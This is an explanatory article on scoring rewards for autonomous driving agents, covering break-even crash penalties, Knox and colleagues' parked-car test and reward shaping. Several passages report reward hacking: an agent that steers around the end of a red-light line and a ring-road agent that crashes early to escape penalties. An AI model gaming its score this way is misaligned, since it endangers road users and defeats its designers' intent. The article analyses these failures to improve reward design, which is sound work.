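# Scoring incentives for autonomous driving agents: cumulative penalties, rare catastrophes and trade-offs between harms

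## How driving agents are scored

An autonomous driving agent is a computer program that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle. Several times a second, it takes in a description of its surroundings, such as camera images or a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, and outputs a command. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In much current research, the policy is a neural network rather than a set of handwritten rules. Engineers write a score, which is a formula that turns a stretch of driving into a number, and a computer searches for a policy that makes that number as high as possible.

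A driving agent's score has to cover very different things, because a good drive reaches its destination in reasonable time, does not throw the passengers about, keeps to traffic law and hits nobody. The first difficulty of the field given in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is that the designer must find all the attributes that matter, measure each one, and combine them into a single real number. Combining them puts a jolt to a passenger and the death of a pedestrian on the same scale.

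### Reward, return and expected return

Scores are used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each short step of simulated time, often 0.1 seconds, the agent receives a number called the reward. A session (an "episode" in the technical literature) is one complete drive, from the start until the agent reaches its destination, runs out of time or is shut down. The return is the sum of the rewards over a session.

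Traffic varies from one session to the next, and many policies choose partly at random, so one policy earns many different returns. Training aims at their average:

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here π is the policy, R₁ to R_T are the rewards at each step of a session, and E is the expected value, the average over all sessions the policy might produce. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many sessions estimates it. Training algorithms often discount later rewards, giving them slightly less weight. Knox and colleagues regard this as an aid to learning, not part of the task, and the formula leaves it out.

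Suppose a score gives 1 point for every 100 metres of progress on a 2-kilometre route, and subtracts 0.1 for each hard braking and 10 for a collision. Policy A brakes hard five times per drive and normally earns 20 − 0.5 = 19.5. In one drive out of a hundred, it hits something halfway, after all five brakings, and earns 10 − 0.5 − 10 = −0.5. Its expected return is 0.99 × 19.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5), or about 19.3. Policy B never hits anything but brakes hard ten times per drive, and earns 19.0 every time. A learning algorithm that maximises this score will favour A. These numbers are invented, but three of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues document in detail also have a collision penalty of 10, with other terms on various scales.

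### Planners, candidate trajectories and benchmarks

Some driving agents use a motion planner instead of learning by trial and error. The planner computes a path for the next few seconds, with a speed at each point, by minimising a cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so it raises the same questions about weights. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that uses a value of −1.5 for a collision and weights of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. Changing the weights had only minor effects on performance on a benchmark of hard traffic scenes. Removing a term altogether did more damage, and removing the progress term did the most. This is some evidence that the choice of terms can matter more than their exact weights, although average performance on a benchmark is a weak guide to how a planner handles a very unlikely crash.

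Other systems generate several candidate trajectories while driving, score each one and follow the best. This selection can override what the network that proposed the candidates learned. Some designs also use the score for training. In one system that Knox and colleagues describe, a planner searches for the trajectory that minimizes a cost function, and the negative of that cost becomes the reward for a learning program that issues higher-level commands such as "speed up".

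The last use of a score is as a benchmark for comparing finished driving systems. A benchmark score need not be used in training, but developers revise their systems to raise it, so it also affects how the systems drive, though more slowly than a score used in training.

### What goes into the number

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that train or test agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The counts below are tallies of the papers that the review cites for each reward term. One paper can appear in many rows.

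| Family | Ingredient (number of papers) | When it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | any collision (72) | on the event |
| Progress | keeping near a target speed (59); reaching the goal (26); distance travelled towards it (14) | every step, except for the goal |
| Lane position | distance from the lane centre (38); heading (31); leaving the road (9); crossing lane markings (5); changing lane (3) | mostly every step |
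| Comfort | large or abrupt steering (21); braking (5); jerk, the rate of change of acceleration (4) | every step |
| Traffic rules | speeding, or in some papers standing still (13); red lights, stop signs and similar (7) | while the violation lasts, or on the event |
| Time | running out of time (4) | at the end |
| Proximity | distance to close obstacles (3) | every step |

About seven in ten of the papers in the review penalise collisions, and fewer than one in ten penalises running a red light or a stop sign. The review lists eleven papers as ending a session at a collision but does not list them as penalising one. If such a design has no separate penalty for ending early, an agent that crashes loses only the reward it would have gone on to collect.

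The families are less distinct than they look in the table. Delavari and colleagues classify lane-keeping under safety, while Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, put it under traffic rules. Abouelazm and colleagues also found nine publications whose rewards left out comfort. An agent trained on such a reward has no incentive to avoid a rough ride unless the roughness also lowers another part of its reward.

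The simplest collision term is a fixed deduction, which treats a scrape at walking pace and a pedestrian struck at speed alike. Some designers scale the deduction by the type of road user or by speed. Knox and colleagues and Abouelazm and colleagues both discuss a reward that deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in metres per second, so the agent loses 1,500 points for a collision at 1 metre per second and 100,500 for one at 10 metres per second. A proximity term penalises danger before a collision happens. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if everyone holds their present course and speed. Below some threshold the agent loses points at every step, and in some designs the penalty grows as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend both a one-off deduction for the crash and a continuous term for the risk.

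For trade-offs between harms, the most important differences between penalties are size and frequency. Per-error penalties are small deductions for minor errors, such as hard braking or leaving the lane, while catastrophic penalties are deductions for rare, severe harms, such as striking a pedestrian. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a full list of penalties and rewards for agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves. At the strictest settings, an agent loses 0.01 points for every 0.1-second step in which it accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 metres per second squared. It loses 1 + 0.1v points for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in metres per second, so a collision at 10 metres per second loses it 2 points. It gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses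 a similar reward, with coefficients of 3.0 for collisions and 0.05 for comfort.

Designers often choose a large penalty to rank one objective above the others. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, sets a large collision penalty so that collision avoidance "dominates all other driving objectives". This works when the choice is between one certain crash and one hard braking. But expected return multiplies the crash penalty by the probability of a crash, so hundreds of small penalties can outweigh it when a crash is unlikely.

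### Shaping and gaming

Many of the terms in the table reward behaviour, such as staying near the centre of a lane, that the designer thinks will lead to good outcomes, rather than the outcomes themselves. Adding such terms to make learning easier is called reward shaping. Designers do this because most of what matters about a drive is clear only at its end, and a program that receives a single number after several minutes has little basis for working out which of its thousands of actions led to it.

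Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, such as rewards for overtaking or penalties for changing lanes or not steering straight. These are rules of thumb, and each is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the set of best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined most closely discussed such a guarantee. In one of those eight papers, on simulated racing, the developers observed that their car missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

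Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is gaining score in a way that the rules allow but the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from gaps in the simulated environment, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. Sisask and colleagues, who trained driving agents on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, found an example near that boundary. In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and a vehicle is penalised for crossing it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, and one policy learned to pull into that lane and drive around the end of the line, avoiding the penalty. The team inspected 110 red-light violations in later tests and attributed about 16 per cent of them to this manoeuvre.

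### When the reward and the benchmark disagree

The other 84 per cent arose because the CARLA benchmark, on which the team tested its policies, counts violations that training did not penalise. Training penalised the agent if any part of the vehicle touched the line at a red light. The benchmark also counts a violation when the light turns red after the vehicle has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection. In addition, it counts rolling through a stop sign, which training did not penalise because the team treated all stop lines as yield lines.

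The effect on the ranking was large. On one set of CARLA routes, the policy completed 84 per cent of the distance on average and hit other vehicles no more often than Gigaflow, the earlier system the team was trying to reproduce. The policy's driving score, which is route completion reduced for each infraction, was 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Sisask and colleagues' explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Gigaflow, as far as they know, modelled traffic lights in much the same way and committed hardly any red-light violations.

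A reward and a benchmark score are therefore different even when they look alike, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. By the same count as before, 54 of the papers in Delavari and colleagues' review report the return when they evaluate an agent, and 11 report a driving score. Returns can be compared fairly only between agents that share a reward function. But Knox and colleagues point out that if an agent crashes often and a paper omits its return, a reader cannot tell whether the agent failed to maximise its reward or maximised a bad one.

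Using the benchmark score directly as the reward would close the gap, but a model could then learn to game the benchmark. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares a planned trajectory with up to three that human raters have graded. The standard score checks the plan at only two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, and counts only the best match. A model trained on this score could let the path wander between the two checkpoints, or match whichever graded trajectory was easiest. The developers therefore kept the standard score to report results and trained on a modified version, which checks the plan every second from 1 to 5 seconds ahead and takes a weighted average over the graded trajectories.

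### Adding, multiplying, gating

Designers combine penalties in three main ways. They can add up the points for each penalty, with or without weights, as in most of the rewards reviewed by Abouelazm and colleagues. They can multiply the score by a factor below one for each error, so that the same error takes more points off a drive that was otherwise going well. Or they can multiply the whole score by a gate, a factor that falls to zero or to a fraction when the agent breaks a serious rule.

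Real scores combine different kinds of penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors such as lane alignment, speed, time to collision and comfort. No factor can fall below 0.1, so poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it negative. The score then subtracts further penalties for near-critical violations. A separate rule covers collisions and departures of more than half a metre from the drivable area.

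When the terms of a reward are badly balanced, the agent's behavior often shows it early. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a high reward for speed that was meant to make the car drive fast and far. The car only ever accelerated and soon crashed, so the developers cut the speed reward. Such tuning is normal practice. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

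Adjusting the weights by trial and error can correct frequent problems but miss rare ones. A policy that crashes once in a thousand drives has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred test drives without a crash, and its average score may well be higher than that of a more careful policy, as policy A's was. If no crash occurs, people watching the test drives would see no reason to change the weights. This raises the question of when maximising the total score leads an agent to accept a rare severe harm.

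## How adding up penalties puts a price on a crash

When a reward adds up its terms, a crash penalty lowers the expected return only in proportion to how often crashes happen. Simple algebra then shows exactly when an agent gains by crashing more often.

### The break-even penalty

Take two policies that drive the same trips. The riskier one saves m points of small penalties per session, but adds q to the probability of a crash. If a crash costs K points, the riskier policy gains m points per session and loses q × K points on average. It therefore scores higher whenever

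K < m/q

The fraction m/q is the break-even penalty. Any crash penalty below it favours the riskier policy.

Suppose each trip earns 100 points and each minor error, such as hard braking, subtracts 1. A patient policy makes 10 minor errors per session and crashes once in 1,000,000 sessions. A hurried policy makes 2 minor errors per session and crashes once in 1,000 sessions. A parked car scores 0. For simplicity, a crash subtracts K points and changes nothing else about the session.

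At K = 1,000, the hurried policy averages 100 − 2 − 1 = 97 points and the patient one averages 100 − 10 − 0.001 = 89.999. The hurried policy scores higher even though it crashes a thousand times as often. Here m is 10 − 2 = 8 and q is 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999, so the break-even penalty is m/q, or about 8,008.

| Crash penalty K | Hurried | Patient | Parked | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97 | 89.999 | 0 | hurried |
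| 50,000 | 48 | 89.95 | 0 | patient |
| 1,000,000 | −902 | 89 | 0 | patient |
| 100,000,000 | −99,902 | −10 | 0 | parked |

The hurried policy scores worse than the parked car once K exceeds 98,000, and the patient policy does once K exceeds 90 million. The patient policy is therefore the best of the three only when K is between about 8,008 and 90 million.

The figure of 8,008 is also about how many minor errors are added for each crash avoided by switching from hurried to patient driving. Over a million sessions, the hurried policy crashes 1,000 times and makes 2 million minor errors, while the patient policy crashes once and makes 10 million. Switching therefore avoids 999 crashes and adds 8 million minor errors. Since the penalty for a minor error is 1 point, K is the number of minor errors that the scoring treats as equal to one crash. Setting K = 1,000 treats a crash as exactly as bad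 as 1,000 hard brakings.

The wide range from 8,008 to 90 million depends on which policies are available. A third policy might make 5 errors per session and crash once in 100,000 sessions. Compared with the patient policy, it saves 5 points and adds a crash risk of 0.000009, so its break-even penalty is about 556,000. A designer who set K at 100,000 to rule out the hurried policy would now get the third one, which crashes ten times as often as the patient policy. No finite K rules out every such trade, because an agent always gains by accepting less than m/K of extra crash risk to save m points. The designer does not know in advance which of these trades the agent will learn to make.

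If a crash also ends the session, the agent loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, on top of K. But if the rest of the session would have brought mostly penalties, the agent avoids them by crashing, so the crash lowers its total score by less than K.

### Reading the price off a published reward

Only the ratios between the terms matter. Multiplying every term by ten changes no decision, so a crash penalty of 10 or 1,000 means nothing by itself. Abouelazm and colleagues criticize hand-set collision penalties as hard to interpret because the effect of each depends on the size of the other terms.

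At the strictest setting of the reward Sisask and colleagues use for their self-play agents, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints, or the penalty for 20 seconds of rough driving. If the collision coefficient is at least 0.5, a collision with another vehicle also removes the agent from the road, so it can't reach its remaining waypoints. If the coefficient is lower, the agent keeps driving after the collision.

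The team draws the coefficient at random between 0 and 1 for each agent, so some agents receive almost no penalty for a collision. The purpose is to create a varied population of drivers to train against. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* extends this idea by feeding the reward weights to a single neural network as an input. Changing only those weights makes the network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously.

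### A drive that ends in a crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues devised a test for whether a crash penalty is far too low. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car to a certain collision, and checked whether published reward functions also score the parked car higher.

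They sampled 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, and some from venues specialising in driving. They studied 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, its discounting, the length of its time steps and the conditions that end a session, so the team wrote to the developers for the missing details. They could apply the test to nine of the 10 reward functions, but not to the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task.

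Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing drive a higher return than the parked car. The table lists the returns Knox and colleagues calculated.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
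| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving with a preset target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Knox and colleagues' appendix gives a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd-driving task, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table instead uses the value calculated from the full penalty, which also reproduces their stated final result. Several other figures rely on assumptions, such as a 1-kilometre route where the original paper gives no length. Knox and colleagues also caution against judging the racing game by the safety standards of real roads.

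All seven rewards that failed add or subtract points at every step according to the car's speed or the distance it covers, so a car that crashes halfway keeps about half of the points for a full trip. Under the original CARLA reward, which gives 1 point per metre, the crashing car gets 500 points for its 500 metres and 3 for gaining speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The two rewards that passed have no term for speed or distance. One gives 1 point on arrival, and the other only deducts points for time, acceleration and collisions.

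Penalties for waiting can have the same effect. In the roundabout task, the agent loses 10 points for a crash and 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, so it loses as much by standing still for ten seconds as by crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case where an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but an agent trained on such a reward may score higher by driving into the obstacle, because the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for the collision.

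### How much risk a score accepts

Passing this test is a low bar, because it involves a crash that is certain. Knox and colleagues therefore asked what probability of crashing would make driving and staying parked equally good. Call the return of a successful drive G(success), and so on. The score is indifferent when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where p is the probability that a drive succeeds. Such a p exists under a standard assumption of utility theory, the continuity axiom, if the parked car ranks between the other two outcomes. Solving for p gives

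p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The accident risk at the indifference point is 1 − p. A policy that crashes more often than this scores worse than not driving. People seem to weigh the same trade-off when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm.

A probability per trip is hard to compare between tasks, since one trip may be 20 metres long and another 10 kilometres. Knox and colleagues therefore converted it to a distance:

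kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in kilometres

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-route driven before the crash.

In the intersection task, the agent loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of about 20 metres, which takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. Putting the returns from the table into the formula gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. A car that crashes in one crossing out of six, or once every 0.11 kilometres, therefore scores about as well as one that stays put. The crowd-driving reward is stricter, with p = 0.962 and one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

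For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate when those drivers are drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. The true gap is probably smaller, because the human figure leaves out collisions that nobody reports to the police, while a simulator may count every touch. But unreported scrapes seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

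The conversion also gives a quick way to judge any reward based on distance. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre driven, 0 for staying parked and a penalty of K points per crash, with no other terms. The route length then cancels out of the formula, and the indifference point is one crash every K metres. For parking to score higher than a driver who crashes every 2,000 kilometres, the penalty must exceed 2 million points, far above published penalties of 10 or 100.

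The indifference point marks the worst driving that still scores better than parking. It doesn't predict how a trained agent will drive. In the example of the hurried and patient policies, a penalty of K = 50,000 gives the hurried policy 48 points, well above the parked car, even though it crashes once in 1,000 sessions. The patient policy scores higher still and will be preferred if training finds it. A poor result on the test means that an agent with no better policy available scores more by driving dangerously than by parking. Whether a better policy is available depends on the traffic and the learning algorithm.

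### The same test on two recent rewards

Knox and colleagues' sample ends in 2020. A later paper, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), uses a reward simple enough to test in a few lines. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. There are no other terms, so a parked car scores 0. These agents are meant to simulate other road users when engineers test autonomous vehicles, not to drive real cars, but the developers say reliability is their main aim. Cornelisse and colleagues did not run the indifference test, so the calculation below applies the formula above to their weights.

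If a crash ended the drive, the three returns would be 1 for success, 0 for parking and −0.75 for a crash. Then p = 0.75/1.75, or 3/7, and driving would be worthwhile as long as the agent crashed in fewer than four drives out of seven. At that threshold, the agent would cover 1.25 route lengths per collision. The routes come from nine-second recordings of real traffic, so even a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover only 270 metres. The agent would therefore be indifferent between driving and parking at one collision every 340 metres or less. Cornelisse and colleagues quote human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in the harder traffic of San Francisco.

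In their simulator, however, a crash does not end the drive. An agent that collides once and then reaches its goal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is more than the parked car scores. The break-even formula gives the same result for an agent that is about to run out of time and can reach its goal only by forcing its way past another vehicle. It stands to gain m = 1 and risks K = 0.75, so m/K is above 1 and the attempt raises its score even if a single collision is certain.

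The trained agents nevertheless collided rarely by the standards of such simulations. In 10,000 scenes unseen in training, an average of 99.8 per cent reached their goals and 0.44 per cent collided. This is probably because a safe route to the goal nearly always existed, since a human driver had completed each one in the original recording, and a clean arrival scores four times as much as an arrival with one collision. The result fits the view of the indifference point as an upper limit on the risk worth taking under a score. Still, 0.44 per cent of nine-second drives is roughly one collision every 60 kilometres on the generous assumption about speed, far worse than the human rates. The experiment did not vary the collision weight, so it is unclear how much a higher weight would narrow that gap.

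*Dreaming Across Towns* (Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) uses a reward with many more terms. The agent loses 500 points for a collision and 5 for touching a lane marking, and gains 200 for reaching the goal. At each step, it also loses 1 point for every metre per second by which its speed differs from 5 metres per second, and 2 more points if it is nearly stationary. A stationary car therefore loses about 7 points per step. At 20 steps per second, that adds up to about 1,400 points in the ten seconds before the simulator ends the session for lack of movement. A car that drives cleanly at the target speed and then hits something loses 500 points, less whatever it has gained for progress. By this calculation, which again is not the developers' own, crashing scores at least 900 points better than standing still.

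The cause here is the penalty for standing still, not a low penalty for crashing. The streets in this experiment also had no other traffic or pedestrians, so the agent had little reason to wait. In a busy town, the same reward would penalise a car about 140 points per second for stopping at a crossing, and the total would exceed the penalty for a collision in under four seconds.

### Why not simply raise the penalty?

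The usual objection to fixing this with an enormous K is that the car will then stay parked. Early in training, an agent drives badly and crashes often. With a very large crash penalty, it scores better by not driving at all, so it learns to do that. It then gets no practice and never improves.

In the example with the patient policy, suppose K is 1,000,000, a value at which patient driving is clearly best. A beginner that makes 10 errors per session and crashes once in ten sessions averages about −99,900 points, far worse than parking. As the beginner improves, driving continues to score worse than parking until the crash rate falls below 90 in a million sessions, or about one in 11,000. The beginner would gain by driving only if K were below 900, but with K that low, a fully trained agent would choose to hurry.

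Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a low penalty. They suggest two alternatives. The first is to start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that the agent never starts as a beginner. The second is to treat the leniency as temporary reward shaping. The designer fixes the true collision weight at a level that suits real roads, starts training with a much smaller weight and raises it step by step as the agent improves. Once the weight reaches its true value, the shaping ends and the agent maximises the intended reward.

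They also point out a flaw in the case for a permanently low penalty. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner becomes too lenient as the agent improves. The true reward is part of the task's definition, so they think it should not depend on the agent's skill.

The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes their checks. A gradual increase also has a practical problem, because by the time the penalty reaches its highest level, the agent crashes too rarely to learn much from it.

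An agent can also fail to move for reasons other than an excessive crash penalty. Khan Khanzada and Kwon trained eleven variants of their agent on the same reward, under which an agent that stands still scores very poorly. One variant moved at about 1 kilometre per hour in both test towns and never reached a goal, while most of the others averaged between 15 and 28. They attribute the failure to an added training objective that damaged the agent's internal representation of the road. Lowering the collision penalty in response would have made the reward worse without fixing the problem.

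### When a trade is acceptable

Adding up penalties need not give bad results. Driving anywhere means accepting some risk of a crash, and under the patient policy that risk is one in a million. Knox and colleagues argue that trading one real goal against another can be right. In their example, a penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, which is occasionally needed to avoid a collision, so the penalty could in principle cause a crash. If the designer has weighted both terms correctly, the collision penalty is so much larger than the fuel penalty that the effect on the number of collisions should be negligible.

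This defence depends on the weights being correct. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the terms in money, including a value for reducing the risk of death, instead of setting the weights by trial and error. They do not extend the defence to shaping terms. When fuel is priced correctly, an agent that saves it gains more value than it gives up. But an agent that earns points for staying in the centre of its lane may give up safety for something nobody wanted for its own sake, which raises its total score while making its driving worse.

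## How small penalties and catastrophic penalties interfere

The break-even penalty comes from comparing whole policies, but an agent chooses one action at a time, and small penalties can change what it does in the seconds before a crash. Some lower the score too much for a precaution to be worthwhile. In other cases, the form of the reward makes a crash lower the score too little, and a larger crash penalty may then have no effect.

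### The price of a precaution

Suppose an agent can brake hard for a hazard ahead. Braking costs c points and a crash costs K. If braking lowers the probability of a crash by Δp, it saves Δp × K points on average, so the agent gains by braking only when

Δp > c/K

With penalties of 5 points for hard braking and 100 for a collision, the break-even formula implies that braking improves the agent's expected score only when the chance of a collision is above 5 per cent. If a child at the kerb has a 4 per cent chance of running out, the agent scores better on average by not braking. An agent that meets twenty such hazards and never brakes has a 56 per cent chance of hitting someone, since 1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56. If the session ends at the first crash, the agent loses 56 points on average, whereas it would lose 100 by braking all twenty times.

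The cost c includes everything the agent gives up by being careful, and lost time is often the largest part. In the intersection task that Knox and colleagues examined, the penalty is 0.2 points for waiting four seconds and 10 points for a collision, so the threshold is 2 per cent. The threshold is much lower in their crowd-driving task, at about 1 in 8,500, because the penalty is 3 points for a three-second delay and 25,500 points for hitting a pedestrian at 5 metres per second.

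The indifference point is the same threshold applied to parking, the accident risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. For the crowd-driving reward, it is 3.8 per cent. A reward can therefore allow little accident risk for the sake of avoiding a short delay, but allow much more when the choice is whether to drive.

Tesla scores its human customers in a similar way and uses the result to set insurance premiums. The formula in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* multiplies its factors instead of adding them, but it also penalises braking harder than 0.3 g, about 3 metres per second squared. None of its factors is an actual collision. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* describes how its writer scored 97 for the day instead of 100 after stopping hard for a light that had just turned yellow. InsideEVs' *Tesla Safety Score Needs Work* describes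 a test drive in which the driver ignored red lights without losing points, so the rules of that time could penalise a driver for stopping hard at a light but not for running it.

It is unclear whether drivers acted on this incentive. Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quotes a driver who claimed to have raised his score by not braking for a cyclist, but the remark is unverified and may be a joke. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) argues that nobody would hit a person to avoid a small deduction. That seems right for people, who have their own reasons to avoid a crash, but a trained agent has no reason to avoid one beyond its reward.

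The usual fix is to raise K or to stop penalizing braking when there is a good reason for it. Tesla now leaves braking out of the formula when the car detects a yellow light. Tesla warns that its cars miss some yellow lights, and drivers who brake for those still lose points.

### When a crash ends the penalties

Many simulators end the session at a collision, so the agent receives no further rewards or penalties. If the agent would lose a net L points by driving on, and the crash penalty is K, it scores higher by crashing whenever L is greater than K. For example, an agent that would lose a net 300 points to lateness penalties scores 100 points higher by crashing if the crash penalty is 200.

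*Reward Redesign*, one developer's account of training a car on a simulated ring road, describes an agent that learned to collide early. The reward penalised errors in speed and spacing as well as hard use of the controls, and it was never positive. The agent lost about 0.5 points per step, or 2,500 over a full session of 5,000 steps, but only 1 point for a collision. Crashing at step 100 ended the session and so avoided more than 2,400 points in penalties. The developer first blamed an emergency-braking filter that checked only a tenth of a second ahead, and traced the problem to the reward after a second safety layer had also failed.

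The developer's repair turns the cost into a reward that is never negative:

r = max(J_max − J, 0) / J_max

J is the total cost at a step and J_max is the worst possible cost. Perfect driving earns 1 point per step and a crash earns 0, so an agent that crashes loses all the points it would have earned later. The developer reports that the safety layer worked after this change but gives no collision counts. The proposed design also switches the simulator's own collision avoidance back on, which makes it hard to tell how much effect the new reward had by itself.

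Farama's *Rewards*, the documentation of the driving simulator highway-env, adopts the same rule and forbids negative rewards in most tasks because they may encourage an agent to end a session by crashing. It justifies rescaling rewards on the grounds that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that holds only if every session has the same length. Adding 1 point per step gives a session of 5,000 steps 5,000 extra points and a session of 100 steps only 100. This difference is why the repair discourages an agent from crashing to end a session.

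Rewarding every step can cause the opposite problem, in which the agent delays finishing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the session early. The best choice is to stop at once if each step earns −1 and to continue as long as possible if each step earns +1. A driving agent that earns 1 point per step and arrives at step 1,000 out of 5,000 gives up 4,000 points, so it will delay arriving unless the arrival bonus is larger. This problem did not arise on the ring road, which has no destination.

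When rewards are never negative, an agent also loses little by crashing late. The task in Farama's *Highway* lasts 40 seconds. If an agent earns the same amount every second, crashing after 4 seconds loses it nine-tenths of the session's reward, while crashing after 38 seconds loses it one-twentieth. The agent can exploit this only if it can tell how much time is left. Removing an agent when it collides, without deducting any points, is an option that Cornelisse and colleagues discuss, and it has a similar weakness. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of getting there loses only 0.1 points on average by crashing.

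An agent can also limit its losses by ending the session without a crash. Under one town-driving reward in Knox and colleagues' appendix, the session ends with a loss of 50 points for a collision or for running out of time, 10 for running a red light and 1 for being in the wrong lane. An agent that is about to run out of time therefore loses fewer points if it leaves its lane. Delavari and colleagues list a less common rule that ends the session once the agent has accumulated a large negative reward. If the limit is −500, an agent heading for −2,000 gains by reaching the limit quickly.

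Designers can instead treat the crash as an interruption. The learning algorithm then adds its own estimate of the score for the rest of the session, so crashing no longer cancels the remaining penalties. The developer of the ring-road agent tried this and concluded that it added complexity without fixing the incentive. Further experience also cannot directly correct the estimate, because the drive never continues after the crash.

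### Caps and floors

Some rewards cap the penalty for a crash. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in CARLA with a collision penalty of 20 points or half the return so far, whichever is smaller. The penalty for running a red light is 20 points or 30 per cent of the return so far. The agent earns points for the distance it covers and 100 points for stopping at its destination, and a collision does not by itself end the session.

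| Return so far | Collision penalty | Red-light penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |

At 1 point per metre, an agent that crashes in the first ten metres loses at most 5 points. The penalty also shrinks with each crash if the agent makes no further progress. An agent with 40 points that hits four things in this way loses 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5 points. Neither penalty can take away the whole return, so an agent that moves forward always scores more than a parked car, however often it crashes. The cap thus prevents the agent from learning to stay parked, but it does so by removing the indifference point. The paper is about how agents explore and does not test how the cap affects the collision rate.

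Economists have studied the same two weaknesses in law. George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law gives someone who has committed an assault no further reason not to kill. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages a person from moving on to a worse offence. The driving score also lacks marginal deterrence once the agent has about 67 points, because hitting a pedestrian then carries no larger penalty than running a red light.

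The small penalty for early crashes resembles the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell described in a 1986 paper of that name. People cannot pay more in damages than they own, so those who own little have too little reason to take care. Similarly, an agent with a return of 4 points can lose only 2 in a crash. Lawmakers often respond by requiring drivers to carry insurance, and a reward designer could do something similar by giving the agent 40 points at the start of every session. The first collision would then remove the full 20 points, even if it happened in the first metre. An agent that stayed parked would also keep the 40 points, so the change would not itself encourage driving.

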